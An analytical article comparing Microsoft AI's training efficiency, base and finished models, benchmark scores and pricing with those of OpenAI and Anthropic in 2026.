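Large efficiency gains over DeepSeek are evidently not unique to MAI. Magic, a startup that says it does not yet have 100,000 chips, reports a 50-fold advantage over DeepSeek, with a range of 45 to 127 depending on the test set. Taken at face value, Magic's result would make its methods at least four times as efficient as Microsoft's, but the two companies used different tests, so that ranking may be wrong.

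Efficient training also makes up for having fewer chips only while rivals train less efficiently. If OpenAI learned to train as efficiently as MAI, the 10²⁶ FLOP it apparently used for GPT-5.6 Sol would be enough for a run four times the size of MAI-Base-2's. Microsoft made that easier in June by publishing a 109-page account of its methods. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who thinks better compute efficiency is a very large part of why AI research is speeding up. To stay ahead in efficiency, MAI has to keep finding improvements faster than its rivals, with far fewer chips for experiments.

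The one-quarter ratio also applies only to pre-training. If both labs each used another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, Microsoft's total would be about 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and OpenAI's about 1.5 × 10²⁶. Microsoft would then have used about half as much compute as OpenAI instead of a quarter. An efficient base model saves a smaller share of a lab's total compute when the lab does more training after pre-training.

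### From a good base model to a good product

OpenAI's history shows that the quality of a base model is only loosely connected to the quality of the finished model. GPT-4's base model scored 0.913 in March 2023, and GPT-5.2's scored 0.888 in December 2025 (lower is better). Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress between those two models came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, had a better base model (0.876) than either GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. According to Raschka, pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

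MAI could end up with a better product than OpenAI from an equally good base model, because it is post-training MAI-Base-2 months after OpenAI finished GPT-5.6 Sol and post-training may have improved since then. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He found that, for a given base-model score, the finished models still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the trend holds for closed models like MAI's and OpenAI's. MAI would also have to be about as good at post-training as OpenAI, and it has much less experience.

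Tests of finished models give conflicting results, which makes the connection harder to see. GPT-6 Astra has a far better base model than GPT-5.6 Sol, but both scored 61 on the general index of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis in its first comparison, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The firm's figures from four weeks later imply a six-point lead for Astra, so it had probably changed the index or retested a model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, gives Astra 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162.

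### MAI's finished models

MAI's main finished text model is still MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro (52.8%) and scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students, and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems. The AIME score is of little use for comparing it with the best models, because 97% is about 29 right out of 30 and leaves almost no room to do better. AI Tools Insight reports 94.5% on the 2026 exam, and a model that had memorized the older questions would probably have dropped further.

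Microsoft AI (2026) claimed only that the model was competitive with others of similar size. *Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a favorable review of the technical report, puts it about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Raters from the data company Surge compared the two models on 1,276 tasks and preferred Microsoft's. Their preference is better evidence than a benchmark score, but Microsoft published the result, and Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's best model at the time.

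MAI has also released a smaller coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, which has the advantage of many real users because Microsoft made it the default in GitHub Copilot. Programmers accept its code about 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, which are also small, cheap models, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*. The result suggests that MAI can make a good inexpensive model for a product Microsoft controls, where it can train the model on the same software that programmers use, but it is not evidence about frontier models.

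By mid-October, Microsoft AI's website listed newer versions of its coding, speech, transcription and image models, but the reasoning model it offered was still MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft cites outside leaderboards for its transcription and image models. For text, it relies on its own published results, which can't be compared directly with the independent scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models.

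Those models have improved a lot since June. In early September Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 five points above GPT-6 Astra on its general index and three points above it as a coding agent. Epoch AI's index puts Astra ahead overall, 166 to 164, but Fable ahead in software engineering. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which both do demanding work with fewer tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Willison (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra scored a little below Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. MAI-Thinking-1 matched Opus 4.6 on one hard test, but Anthropic has replaced its top model more than once since Opus 4.6.

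MAI's other expected advantage was price. In June The Stack reported that MAI's models were supposed to give results similar to or better than those of other frontier models at a quarter to half the cost. OpenAI has since cut its prices. By early September GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. By the end of the month OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol for half that, and it scored five points higher, according to Artificial Analysis. It cost $0.72 per task, down from $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50, left more room for a cheaper competitor, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored within one point of it.

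None of these MAI models is known to build on MAI-Base-2. In October Microsoft said MAI-Base-2 was in post-training and that the company planned to license the finished model's parameters to trusted partners. Microsoft gave no release date, price or benchmark results, and Suleyman's November post added only the base model's score. If the finished model only matches GPT-5.6 Sol, it will have to cost less than $2 and $10 per million tokens to beat what OpenAI was already selling in September.
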